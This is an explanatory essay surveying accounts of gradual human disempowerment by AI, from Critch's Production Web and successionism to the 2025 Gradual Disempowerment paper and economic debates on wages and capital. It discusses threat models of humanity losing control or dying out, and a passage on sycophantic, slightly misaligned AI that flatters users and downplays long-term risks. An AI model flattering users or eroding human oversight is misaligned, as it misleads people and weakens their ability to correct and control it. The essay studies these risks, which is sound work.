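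Connections between the harms can make losing every system much more likely, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a shock has a 10 percent chance of disabling each of five vital systems, such as power and banking. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose the shock has a 10 percent chance of disabling the power, and each further system has a 50 percent chance of failing once the ones before it have failed. The chance of losing all five is then 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or 1 in 160.

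Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly but much weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible, so it is more convincing as a path to a terrible few decades than as a path to extinction. Connections between countries can also aid recovery by helping them send each other food, money and vaccines.

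The two hypotheses call for different precautions. Kasirzadeh compares the controls needed to prevent a decisive catastrophe to those on nuclear weapons, and they would include international monitoring of the most advanced AI. Regulators in each sector would help prevent an accumulative catastrophe by sharing warnings, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

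### Owners who accept extinction

In October 2024, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* (Critch, 2024) used the term "industrial dehumanization" for the gradual automation of all the industries that an economy needs to run without humans. As in the Production Web, this could lead to extinction through pollution, resource depletion or war. Critch also gave a new explanation of why people would let this happen. He expected between 1 and 10 percent of people to tolerate the process, including their own eventual replacement. He called this attitude successionism because it accepts machines as humanity's successors.

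This directly answers Christiano's question about the starving shareholders. Some owners wouldn't mind, and AI that obeyed them perfectly would help them. Critch based the estimate partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which led him to think that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 percent, were comfortable with human extinction if it served other goals. People who talk about humanity's replacement may feel differently when they face it themselves, so these conversations are fairly weak evidence of what they would do.

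Critch put the chance that humanity won't survive the development of AI at 85 percent. Critch attributed 35 percentage points of this to losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly any intellectual work that people can, and the other 50 to gradually ceding control of the Earth after AGI arrives, most likely between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050. These figures imply that if humanity survived the first danger, it would have about a 77 percent chance (50/65) of dying from the second. They are personal judgments, which Critch hoped people would prove wrong by acting on them.

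Critch proposed strengthening industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, agriculture and education. Such companies have a commercial interest in keeping humans alive and would lobby for it. He wanted humanity to capture its regulators, as special interests do. He had co-founded a healthcare company that uses AI to collect patients' medical records, research their questions and help them prepare for appointments.

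Commenters questioned both the danger and the proposed remedy. One pointed out that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power, so the harder task may be to agree on what is happening and what to do about it. Critch expected the process to empower the people who accept it, but this requires some reason why caring about human survival would put an owner at a disadvantage. Another commenter asked how humans could keep regulators on their side without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that humans must keep some of that power to survive. This explains why he wanted to protect these industries, but not how they could keep up with a much larger machine economy.

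### What loyal AI would change

All these authors thought safety requires more than getting one AI system to obey one person. They disagreed about what else could go wrong, and so about how much obedient AI would help.

| Account | Source of the danger | Effect of loyal AI |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | Companies gain by automating and dealing with other automated companies | Helps if their owners can agree to stop |
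| Hendrycks | Systems that spread at people's expense get copied more | Helps if loyal systems can compete |
| Kulveit and Hadshar | The principal's own wishes conflict | Unclear until someone settles the conflict |
| Kasirzadeh | Separate harms weaken society until a shock brings it down | Prevents some accidents, but not attacks or propaganda that people order |
| Critch in 2024 | People who accept extinction gain economic power | Serves them as well as anyone else |

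An international agreement to slow automation would do most against the dangers that depend on competition, and much less to stop a criminal who wants to black out a continent. The warning signs also differ. In the Production Web, life keeps getting better until people have lost control, whereas in Kasirzadeh's example it gets visibly worse for years. That decline gives people more reason to act but leaves them less able to cooperate.

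These five accounts reach similar conclusions, but they do not amount to five pieces of evidence, because they mostly rely on stories and analogies, and Critch wrote or co-wrote two of them. Evidence for one account may not support the others. A blackout that spread from one country to another, for example, would support Kasirzadeh's view of fragile societies but provide almost no evidence about whether selection favors selfish AI.

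## Gradual disempowerment, the 2025 restatement

The stories of 2021 to 2024 describe how people might lose control of the world, but they barely explain why economies and governments serve people as well as they do now. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts with that question and argues that these systems treat people fairly well partly because they can't run without them. Companies need workers and customers, armies need soldiers, governments need taxpayers, and songs need people to write and sing them. If AI can fill these roles better or more cheaply, people will no longer be needed in them, and much of the good treatment may disappear.

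Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud wrote the paper. In July 2025 they presented a shorter version, *Position* (2025), at the machine-learning conference ICML. They regard an irreversible loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in itself, and think it could plausibly end in extinction.

People keep these systems serving their interests in two ways. They exercise explicit control when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence, which works without anyone choosing to use it. A company that lets its workers fall ill produces less, so it has a reason to keep them healthy even if it doesn't care about them. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

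The argument in "Gradual Disempowerment" has six steps. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees that they will. They do so because of people's explicit choices and because they rely on human work and thought. As these systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken. The systems also already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will be better than people at pursuing them. Trouble in one system makes trouble in the others worse. If all of them drift in the same direction, people may end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

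The claim that explicit control, such as voting, also weakens needs the most defense, because people who lose their jobs keep their votes. Governments respect election results partly because ignoring them could lead to strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers refusing orders. If machines do the work, generate the tax revenue and replace the soldiers, voters have much less power to enforce the result.

### The economy

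Most people live on wages, which companies pay because they need the work. People's spending then gives companies a reason to make what people want. Earlier machines replaced workers in particular trades, but those workers could usually move to tasks that the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it may compete with people at nearly all cognitive work, including whatever new jobs appear.

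In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how this might happen inside a large office-based company. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that works 20 percent faster and 10 percent better than any junior employee and costs $10,000 a year. Most companies would stop hiring beginners rather than fire everybody at once, because a hiring freeze saves money without the bad publicity of layoffs. The next systems would work better without interruptions from junior staff, and managers would use a recession or a bad quarter to let those staff go. Better systems would then replace middle managers, and eventually some boards might replace the chief executive. Drago and Laine say that the last stage is their most speculative, and that regulation, unions and skeptical investors could slow the whole process.

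Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment in the economy. In the relative case, people get richer but control a shrinking share of economic activity. Suppose people start with all the income, their income grows 2 percent a year, and the economy grows 20 percent a year. After twenty years they are about 49 percent richer, but the economy is 38 times larger and their share of it has fallen to about 4 percent. Most of them would probably think things were going well, even though companies would be making most of their products for other buyers.

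In the absolute case, people can't afford what they need. This can happen with the same numbers if something essential stays scarce. If land prices rise as fast as the economy, people's income after twenty years buys about one twenty-sixth as much land as it did at the start. Farms would have to outbid data centers and power plants for it.

The calculation assumes that human income doesn't keep up with growth. The income of people who own shares in the automated companies might keep up, and much of the later dispute has been about whether it would.

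### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly to mean the beliefs, customs, art and stories that people pass on. Ideas compete for attention, and those that spread aren't always good for the people who hold them. But ideas that harm their holders too much have tended to die out. For example, a sect that forbids its members to work or have children will struggle to survive, because it needs members to spread its teachings and fund it.

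AI could remove this limit by writing the sect's books, translating them, answering questions from the curious and keeping the donations coming in. The sect's ideas could then spread even if they ruined everyone who believed them. AI can also produce new versions of an idea and test them on an audience far faster than a human preacher could, so people would have less time to learn which ideas to distrust. (The sect is an invented example, but the mechanism is the paper's.)

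People would lose influence over culture as its makers, and partly as its audience. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become a competitive substitute for human company as well as for human artists. Someone who spends most evenings talking to an AI companion picks up opinions and habits from it, and has fewer friends who might object to them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because companies that make AI companions earn more when customers stay longer.

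*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a critic of the paper, calls the point about cultural evolution a great one but objects that people decide which culture sells as long as they have most of the money. It adds that those who let AI exploit their weaknesses will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. This is a reasonable reply for harms that people can see within a few years, but it works less well for harms that build up over a generation or that affect everyone, leaving no flourishing people to copy. It also assumes that people keep their economic power, so the argument about culture depends a good deal on the argument about the economy.

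### The state

Governments need people for money, administration and force, so even a dictator has to keep a fair number of them content. The money comes largely from taxes on what people earn and buy. Officials carry out decisions, and can delay or leak the ones they think are wrong. Rulers who want to suppress a protest need soldiers or police who will do it, and many rulers have fallen because the troops wouldn't shoot.

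Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all of these dependencies. Politicians would still nominally make decisions, but they might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain existing law. Officials might come to treat human decision-making as a source of delay or a security risk. AI would also make surveillance much cheaper, and a government with automated police would not depend on officers' willingness to follow its orders.

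The paper's main evidence about such governments comes from rentier states, which get most of their income as rent from natural resources such as oil rather than from taxes on what their citizens produce. These states have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that got most of its revenue from AI companies would be in a similar position.

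Suppose a government taxes wages and profits at 40 percent, and spending $1 billion on schools raises future wages by $4 billion. The government gets $1.6 billion back, so it has a financial incentive to fund schools even if it doesn't care about children. Now suppose AI can do most jobs, so the same spending raises wages by only $1 billion. The government gets back $0.4 billion. If it instead spends the money on power lines for data centers, and this adds $4 billion to the profits of AI companies, it gets back $1.6 billion. It can still choose to fund schools, but it will lose $0.6 billion by doing so.

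Citizens also lose the ability to punish the government. If taxes on wages provide 60 percent of revenue and half the workforce goes on strike, the government loses 30 percent of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If those taxes provide 5 percent, it loses 2.5 percent. The strike would also do much less damage to everything else, since the machines would keep working.

Drago and Laine suggest watching for rich countries' budgets to start looking like those of states that draw much of their revenue from oil or mining. They report that in 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By comparison, oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Their prediction is one of the few in the debate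 that anyone can check against published accounts.

### What resource-rich states show

Resource wealth doesn't always lead to neglect. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades afterward, and both received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell by 94 percent between 1971 and 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell by 59 percent, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

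Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by how much each ruler had to fear a revolt. Elites want to stay in power, so they build a welfare state if the threat is credible. This fits the paper's mechanism rather well, because Omanis benefited from the oil when their ruler still had reason to worry about them. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove that reason by helping rulers detect plots early and giving them drones that can defeat an armed uprising.

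Norway is a counterexample. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and it has one of the highest standards of living in the world, but it was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil but that those already fairly democratic did not, which is encouraging for today's rich democracies.

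Norway is limited evidence, though, because about 70 percent of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and it still needs Norwegians as workers, officials and soldiers. On the other side of the comparison, the Congo is poor despite enormous mineral wealth, but it has also been through terrible wars, so the minerals can't be blamed for all of its poverty. The evidence from these states supports the claim that governments often neglect people they don't need. But even the worst petrostate has needed guards, so the evidence can't show what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

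Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil for a second reason. Oil runs out, so Saudi Arabia has a long-term incentive to develop other industries and the people to staff them. A state that relies on AI for its income may never have to do so, because AI keeps improving.

### How a loss in one domain spreads

If the economy stops serving people, they can ask the state to step in. Governments have limited working hours, taxed monopolies and paid pensions, often under pressure from public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societal systems have often corrected one another in this way, but they worry that AI will weaken all of them at about the same time.

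In the earlier example of a state that depends on AI companies, voters who have lost their jobs demand higher taxes on these companies to pay for a basic income. The companies threaten to move their data centers abroad, and the finance ministry takes the threat seriously because the companies provide most of the budget. They also fund advertising, research, and AI products through which many people get their news. Public opinion becomes less hostile to them. The government settles for a small tax, and the companies keep growing. By the next election, they have more money to spend on influence and voters have less bargaining power.

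Each company in this example lobbies against a tax, as companies do now, and none wants to disempower anybody. Lobbying normally meets resistance from unions, officials who need the public's cooperation, and journalists with their own sources of income. One premise of the example is that AI has already weakened all three.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud described how politics might feel to the citizens of such a country. If a basic income from the government is all they have, they can get ahead only by persuading the government to give their group more. Many would become something like full-time activists and feel they had no choice. They might also have to compete for sympathy with virtual beings who seem kinder and more deserving. The resources that keep one person alive might support millions of these beings, so spending them on a "legacy human" could start to look irresponsible.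 In this scenario, economic change alters the culture, which then makes people's claim on the state harder to defend.

Losses of human influence can reinforce each other without becoming total. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence and lose 10 in the economy, and each loss causes another elsewhere that is half as large. The further losses are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total is 10/(1 − 0.5), or 20 points. If each further loss is instead nine-tenths as large as the one before, the total is 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100 points, and people have no influence left. The paper explains why the losses might feed each other but doesn't estimate how strongly, and the outcome depends on that strength. The strength would also change as people reacted, for instance if a frightening loss in one area made them defend the others harder.

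### What changed since 2021

Kulveit and colleagues link their argument to the Production Web and to the 2020 report, which Krueger also co-wrote. But the new paper differs a good deal from Critch's stories.

| | Production Web (2021) | *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Where people lose influence | Companies, then banks and regulators | Economy, culture and state together |
| Why things went well before | Mostly unexplained | Societal systems needed people |
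| Form of the argument | Short stories | General mechanisms, with historical comparisons |
| How it ends | Everyone dies | People lose influence for good, and may die |

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch listed humans among the "slower and less powerful production processes" that competition eliminates. *Position*, the 2025 paper, describes the same pressure. Its lay summary predicts that decision-makers who resist replacing people will eventually lose their places to those who don't. The paper mainly adds an account of what people lose when they are replaced. In Critch's Production Web, the companies stop appeasing humanity once they no longer need to. The 2025 paper focuses on why they ever needed to, which Critch doesn't go into.

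The 2025 scenario also requires less to go wrong. The companies in Critch's scenario have to use up the oxygen, but a society can disempower its members without damaging the atmosphere. This makes the 2025 scenario easier to believe, although some readers will find it less frightening.

"Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't fully answer Christiano's objection that such stories require misaligned AI. It says that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't sufficient, and part of the disagreement is about who the AI works for. Critch and Krueger had counted a well-organized institution as a single human. An AI system that faithfully serves a ministry or a company is then aligned with its principal, even if the institution has stopped serving the people in and around it. Kulveit has since stressed that most AI works for organizations, which he argues are much less aligned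 with people than they seem. He says that even a chief executive or a prime minister often serves the institution more than directing it.

Duvenaud gives the example of a government that uses a slightly superhuman AI for its own work. Some officials want the AI to care about world peace and others want it to put the country first, so its instructions are muddled, and factions compete to edit them. The AI obeys throughout, although it is hard to say whom. It ends up helping some part of the government to grow, while everybody else is permanently marginalized.

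*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), a small computer experiment, supports the idea that serving one person can harm another. An AI assistant helps one simulated person on a grid while a bystander shares the space. The bystander lost power over the surroundings most often, in 96 percent of the layouts, when the assistant could intervene directly and worked out and pursued its user's goal. The rate was lowest, at 27 percent, when the assistant could intervene directly but tried to increase its user's power instead. More capable assistants weren't always worse for the bystander. But the user still gains in this kind of setting, so the experiment is better evidence that AI could divide people into winners and losers than that everyone could lose.

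That is also the main complaint in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. If the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies had truthful AI to warn them, it argues, it is hard to see how they would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that everybody could lose influence to well-aligned AI, but rates this about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

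The same notes contain an attempt at a stronger version, in which about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries compete, and their AI is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. Customers increasingly prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who use such systems freely get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as that making paperclips for an AI that wants them is as good a use of resources as any. More careful people start fewer AI companies and control less and less. The weak point, according to the notes, is that AI may not stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment. They would either solve the problem or be misaligned enough to cause a more familiar disaster.

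The paper is therefore clearly better than the Production Web at explaining how most people could lose their influence without any AI disobeying its orders, though the improvement is smaller for how the last few powerful people would lose theirs.

### What the authors propose

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to start by measuring how much influence people still have. In the economy, this could mean tracking how much of a country's output comes from AI and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, researchers could track how much of what people read and watch is made by AI. In government, they could look at AI's role in courts, lawmaking and security, and whether laws are getting too complicated for people to understand. Employment figures alone would be a poor measure of influence, because people can keep their jobs long after they stop making decisions.

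"Gradual Disempowerment" also discusses ways to limit AI's influence. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of property, or tax AI revenue and give the money to people. Like the stricter rules in the Production Web, these measures would need very wide adoption to last, and AI companies would have the motive and the money to oppose them.

Other proposals would make people more effective instead. They include faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests and can keep up with other AI systems. These conflict less with competitive pressure. But a delegate can only use the influence its client still has, and using one hands another task from a person to an AI.

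Beyond these measures, *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for research on how to keep a whole civilization aligned with the people in it. Its lay summary says that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Duvenaud has acknowledged one good objection, that AI will advance too quickly for the scenario to unfold. Another co-author has said that the paper should have explained more fully how gradual disempowerment affects the risk of an outright AI takeover, and suspects that it makes a takeover more likely.

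Some critics think that part of the program is a mistake. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* warns that if AI really is well aligned, keeping important decisions in the hands of people, who are often selfish and incompetent, could be a grave error. The program's proponents would presumably answer that nobody can be sure the AI is that well aligned, and that a society that has handed everything over may be unable to take it back.

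### Later versions of the mechanism

Drago and Laine shift attention from systems to the people who run them. Their "intelligence curse" is that powerful actors lose their incentive to invest in everyone else once AI does the work. They agree with the common reply to fears about automation that parents will always want human teachers, but point out that a state may no longer have a reason to fund the schools. They expect humans to control the companies and governments for at least a while. This means they don't need to explain how shareholders or presidents lose power, but it also limits their conclusion. In the best case they describe, the world resembles a richer and more unequal Norway where nobody can rise by talent or hard work. In a worse case, people who were rich when AI arrived become a permanent aristocracy, and the worst case is extinction.

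"Gradual Disempowerment" also explains why a state might follow these incentives even if its leaders would rather not. It cites McInnes and colleagues, who argue that states have to adopt social structures that can compete with those of other states, and that new technology changes which structures are competitive. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary soldiers, after which power spread and inequality fell. For two centuries, free and educated populations have made states strong, but AI might be more like bronze and favor rule by a small elite.

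Their remedies also differ from the 2025 paper's. They want to protect the world against AI catastrophes by technical means, so that fear of those catastrophes doesn't become a reason to centralize power. They also want more responsive democratic institutions, and AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. This last remedy fits badly with their own account of the office, in which AI soon does better work when employees stay out of its way. Tools that help workers may delay their replacement, but only while the workers still add something.

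*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) looks for the cause inside institutions. Officials often neglect dull but important problems in favor of striking minor ones, and the paper rejects the usual explanation that they need help directing their attention. It argues that once AI systems allocate an institution's resources, human deliberation is treated as an expense and a delay, so the institution removes it. People then have no effective way to contest its decisions. If this is right, competition may matter less than Critch thought, because even officials in a government department with no rivals like to save time and money.

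People can also lose influence while keeping their positions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how individuals use AI and defines a kind of disempowerment that can occur in ordinary conversations, when relying on AI distorts someone's picture of reality or leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own. Taking an AI's advice isn't itself a problem. But if teams of people and AI systems produce work that departs from human values, and these teams outcompete people who work alone, the economy and culture could drift away from what people want even if a person signs every document. This is a problem for proposals that require human oversight, since the overseer may have adopted the AI's view.

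*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, and says they share the assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a financial crash or a ban could interrupt it. But the 2025 argument only requires progress to continue until AI can replace most people at most of what societies need them for. A pause after that point would leave the incentives in place.

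## Does competition eliminate those who keep human aims?

Both the Production Web and "Gradual Disempowerment" depend on competition pushing aside anyone who keeps putting people first. Whether that happens depends on how much of a disadvantage caring about people is, which Critch and Christiano debated in 2021. Critch thought that actors who use their resources only to acquire more tend to outcompete those who want something else, such as good relationships with their children. Christiano agreed that competition favors pure accumulators, but thought it did so extremely slowly. He estimated that keeping people safe and comfortable takes so few resources that the effect would hardly matter, unless aligning each AI system with its user turned out to be hard.

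### What it costs to spend on people

In Christiano's example, most of the world reinvests 99 percent of its income, while one group reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest. He estimated that the group's share of the world would roughly halve by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

The simplest growth model gives a milder result. Suppose everyone earns the same rate of return, r, on their wealth and has no other income. If someone saves a fraction s of that income, their wealth grows by a factor of e^(srt) over a time t. If the rest of the world saves 99 percent and its wealth grows by a factor of 10,000, the wealth of a group that saves 95 percent grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900. The group's share of the world's wealth therefore falls to about 69 percent of what it was. To lose half its share over the same period, the group would have to save only about 92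 percent.

| Group's savings rate | Share of the world, compared with its starting share | Wealth, compared with its starting wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900 times |
| 50% | 1% | 105 times |
| 25% | 0.1% | 10 times |

The savings rate in the last row is close to the world's current rate, which Christiano put at 25 percent. People who kept saving at that rate would become ten times richer but have almost no economic influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

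They could also save more as they got richer. Suppose a family owns $1 million, earns 10 percent a year on it and spends $50,000 a year. That is half its income in the first year but a shrinking fraction afterward. After n years it owns $500,000 × (1 + 1.1^n), while a family that spent nothing would own $1 million × 1.1^n. The first family's wealth falls toward half of the second's but never below it. This supports Christiano, because keeping a fixed standard of living reduces a family's share of wealth by at most a fixed fraction, however long the competition goes on.

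Both calculations assume that property is secure, that everyone earns the same return and that nobody gains by acting faster. The assumption about returns matters more than the few percent that Christiano's group spends. If the group saved as much as everyone else but earned only nine-tenths of the return, 10,000-fold growth would leave it with 10,000^(−0.1), or about 40 percent, of its original share. At half the return, it would keep 1 percent. A company that waits for human approval might earn a lower return because it waits.

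Property can also change hands through taxes and war. Christiano noted that taxes typically move far more property from high savers to low savers than differences in saving move the other way, and that wars also have a far larger effect than saving. Taxes would help the group in his example, but it could lose everything if it lost a war.

### A subculture that rivals have to copy

Critch agreed that supporting humans takes very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when ignoring human values might give a larger advantage. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both have very powerful AI and want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares more about efficient business develops within A. The change is too subtle to make the leaders of A and B meet and regulate it. The subculture comes to dominate public debate in A, and its automated companies make A more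 productive than B. By the time A threatens to dominate B, A's leaders are too weak to suppress the subculture, so B lets a similar one grow to keep up. The AI serves the subculture's members, who care little about preserving humanity and eventually lose control themselves.

A small advantage could be enough. If A's economy gains 2 percent a year on B's, the ratio of A's economy to B's will double in 35 years, and the change in any single year may not alarm anyone.

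Christiano asked where the subculture's advantage would come from, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future. He suggested that a company that ignores its shareholders might be easier to build than one they control, or that power-seekers might save nearly everything and move to places with low taxes. Keeping the Earth habitable might also become very expensive compared with the size of the economy, though he didn't find this plausible. Critch answered that people outside the subculture will often find it easiest to gain influence by investing in its companies or copying them. This spreads the subculture's practices, and its members have an incentive to hide where those practices are leading. Christiano replied that this explains why people would copy a successful subculture, but not why it was more successful to begin with.

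A company can copy another's methods without copying its aims. It can buy the same fast negotiating software and pay its profits to shareholders who spend them on schools. Critch's story requires the aims to spread along with the methods, perhaps because the managers who run such companies best care least about anything else. That may be true of some industries, but Critch gave no evidence that it is generally true.

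Christiano himself suggested a better argument for Critch's position, which came from Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai asked why companies stop growing. Large companies have many advantages, but their employees want different things, and the cost of coordinating them rises faster than their number. Managers have to monitor staff, and departments hide information from each other. If all the workers were AI systems aligned with the chief executive, most of these costs would disappear and the company could grow much larger. Dai thought a country might put its whole economy under copies of one AI, perhaps aligned with a supreme leader, and outcompete countries unwilling to do the same.

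One of Dai's examples is a merger of monopolies in different industries. Suppose one company is the only maker of motors and another is the only maker of robots, which need one motor each. There are no other costs, and at a price of p dollars customers buy 12 − p robots. If each company maximizes its own profit, a motor costs $6, a robot costs $9 and customers buy three robots. The motor maker earns $18 and the robot maker earns $9. If one owner runs both companies, the most profitable robot price is $6, customers buy six and total profit rises from $27 to $36. The merged company earns more while charging less, so it would be hard to compete with.

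Critch thought an important part of the Production Web was that the parts of each culture that maximize production would cooperate so well with each other that they would overwhelm the cultures they came from. Christiano asked for an example and considered widget makers in the United States and China. He argued that an American company that gave away its best ideas to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate it. Two monopolies in the Production Web would likewise charge each other whatever price earned them the most. Critch replied that they might agree to lower their prices if both would benefit, as the robot and motor companies would. But Christiano had already pointed out that companies with separate interests face the same bargaining problem as anyone else.

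Christiano's reply seems right about the widget makers, because wanting to produce as much as possible for oneself isn't a shared goal in the way that serving the same person is. Dai's argument also doesn't imply that ruthlessness is an advantage, since a company whose AI systems all served one kind owner would save just as much on coordination as a company whose systems all served a greedy one. Societies that try to accommodate many different people would lose, which is worrying for democracies, but the likely winner is a dictator or a very large company rather than a web of companies that nobody controls. Economists now also discuss whether autocracies could outgrow democracies after AI takes over most work, as Philip Trammell of Stanford did in *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, a Forethought podcast interview.

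The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, that competition may even produce some of the values that Critch expected it to destroy. Plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight, yet they haven't turned into one perfect species, because when one species spreads, others gain by specializing against it. Humans also evolved under fierce competition, and Millidge thinks kindness and a sense of fairness survived because groups that cooperate and punish cheats beat individuals who don't.

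Millidge's argument is a good reply to the claim that competition always leads to pure accumulation, but it depends on demanding conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, gains from trade and a memory of how others behaved. AI systems might meet these conditions among themselves and develop something like honor or friendship. Humans would benefit little if they were much weaker than the AI systems and had nothing to trade.

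### Wages when AI can do every job

The 2021 exchange was about how people use what they own, but most people live mainly on wages. In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, the economist Pascual Restrepo examined what would happen to wages. His model assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

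Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and might include energy, food production and science. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics. In the model, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. If people alone did one kind, its supply would stay fixed and hold back the whole economy. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves because automating it isn't worth the computing power. Fortune (2026) took Restrepo's conclusion to mean that most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to replace.

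Wages don't fall to zero in this model. Suppose the computing power needed to do a designer's job could produce $80,000 of other goods a year. Employing the designer saves that computing power, so the designer's work can be worth up to $80,000. At a higher wage, a company would use AI instead. Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than before AI could do all the work, but they stop rising as the economy grows. If wages were 60 percent of all income and the economy then grew 1,000-fold while total wages stayed the same, wages would fall to 0.06 percent of income.

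Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers can manage about 10^21. Eight billion brains would perform between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27, so computers would need to become 80,000 to 8 million times more powerful to match them. If computing power doubled every year, that would take about 16 to 23 years. Some estimates of the eventual limit on computing power are as high as 10^54, which would make humanity's contribution negligible. This comparison is only a crude guide to wages, though. If AI becomes much more efficient at one job than at others, the cap on that job's wage will fall well before computers match all human brains.

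The model also leaves out land, and a designer on $80,000 couldn't live well if land prices rose as fast as the economy. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) write that natural resources now earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, but they expect this share to approach 100 percent if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

Trammell and Patel explain why wages have kept up so far. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers become plentiful, their owners earn less from each one and workers who can use them earn more. A robot that needs no worker doesn't lose value this way. Trammell and Patel therefore expect nearly all income to go to owners of capital (everything used in production except labor), although wages might still be high in absolute terms.

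Recent data show only slight signs of this. Capital's share of income in developed countries has historically been between 20 and 40 percent. It has reached 44 percent in American businesses outside farming, but the share for the whole American economy is lower and has changed less. Many things could explain a change of that size. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, also noted that the argument combines many separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax on capital.

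### Living on capital

If nearly all income goes to owners, people could live well by owning capital. Many retirees already live without wages, and humans own practically all the capital that would pay for automation. This is a serious objection to gradual disempowerment. It also extends Christiano's argument, since people who own enough can spend a little, reinvest the rest and remain rich indefinitely.

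Many people don't own enough to live on their investment returns. The family with $1 million could spend $50,000 a year forever, but a family with $300,000 that earned the same 10 percent and spent the same amount would run out of money within ten years. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2023 the richest 1 percent of American households held 54 percent of household-owned public stock, and the poorer half held 1 percent. About half of the poorer half's wealth is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots. Poor countries would have a similar problem, because they have been catching up with rich ones largely by employing underused workers more productively.

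Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes an argument that inequality would at least stop growing, because everybody's money would grow at the same rate if everybody had an equally good AI investment adviser. Trammell and Patel doubt this because the rich can buy into private companies that other people can't. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Unequal access could matter because, in the calculation with unequal returns, an investor who earns a tenth less than everyone else eventually loses more than half of their share.

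Trammell and Patel conclude that, without redistribution, the world will eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most and invest with the right amount of risk. This resembles Critch's claim that accumulators win, except that here the accumulators are human families and foundations. Trammell and Patel also expect more rich people to put their money in trusts that stop their heirs from spending it. A trust that reinvested almost everything forever would have human beneficiaries but behave much like one of Critch's companies.

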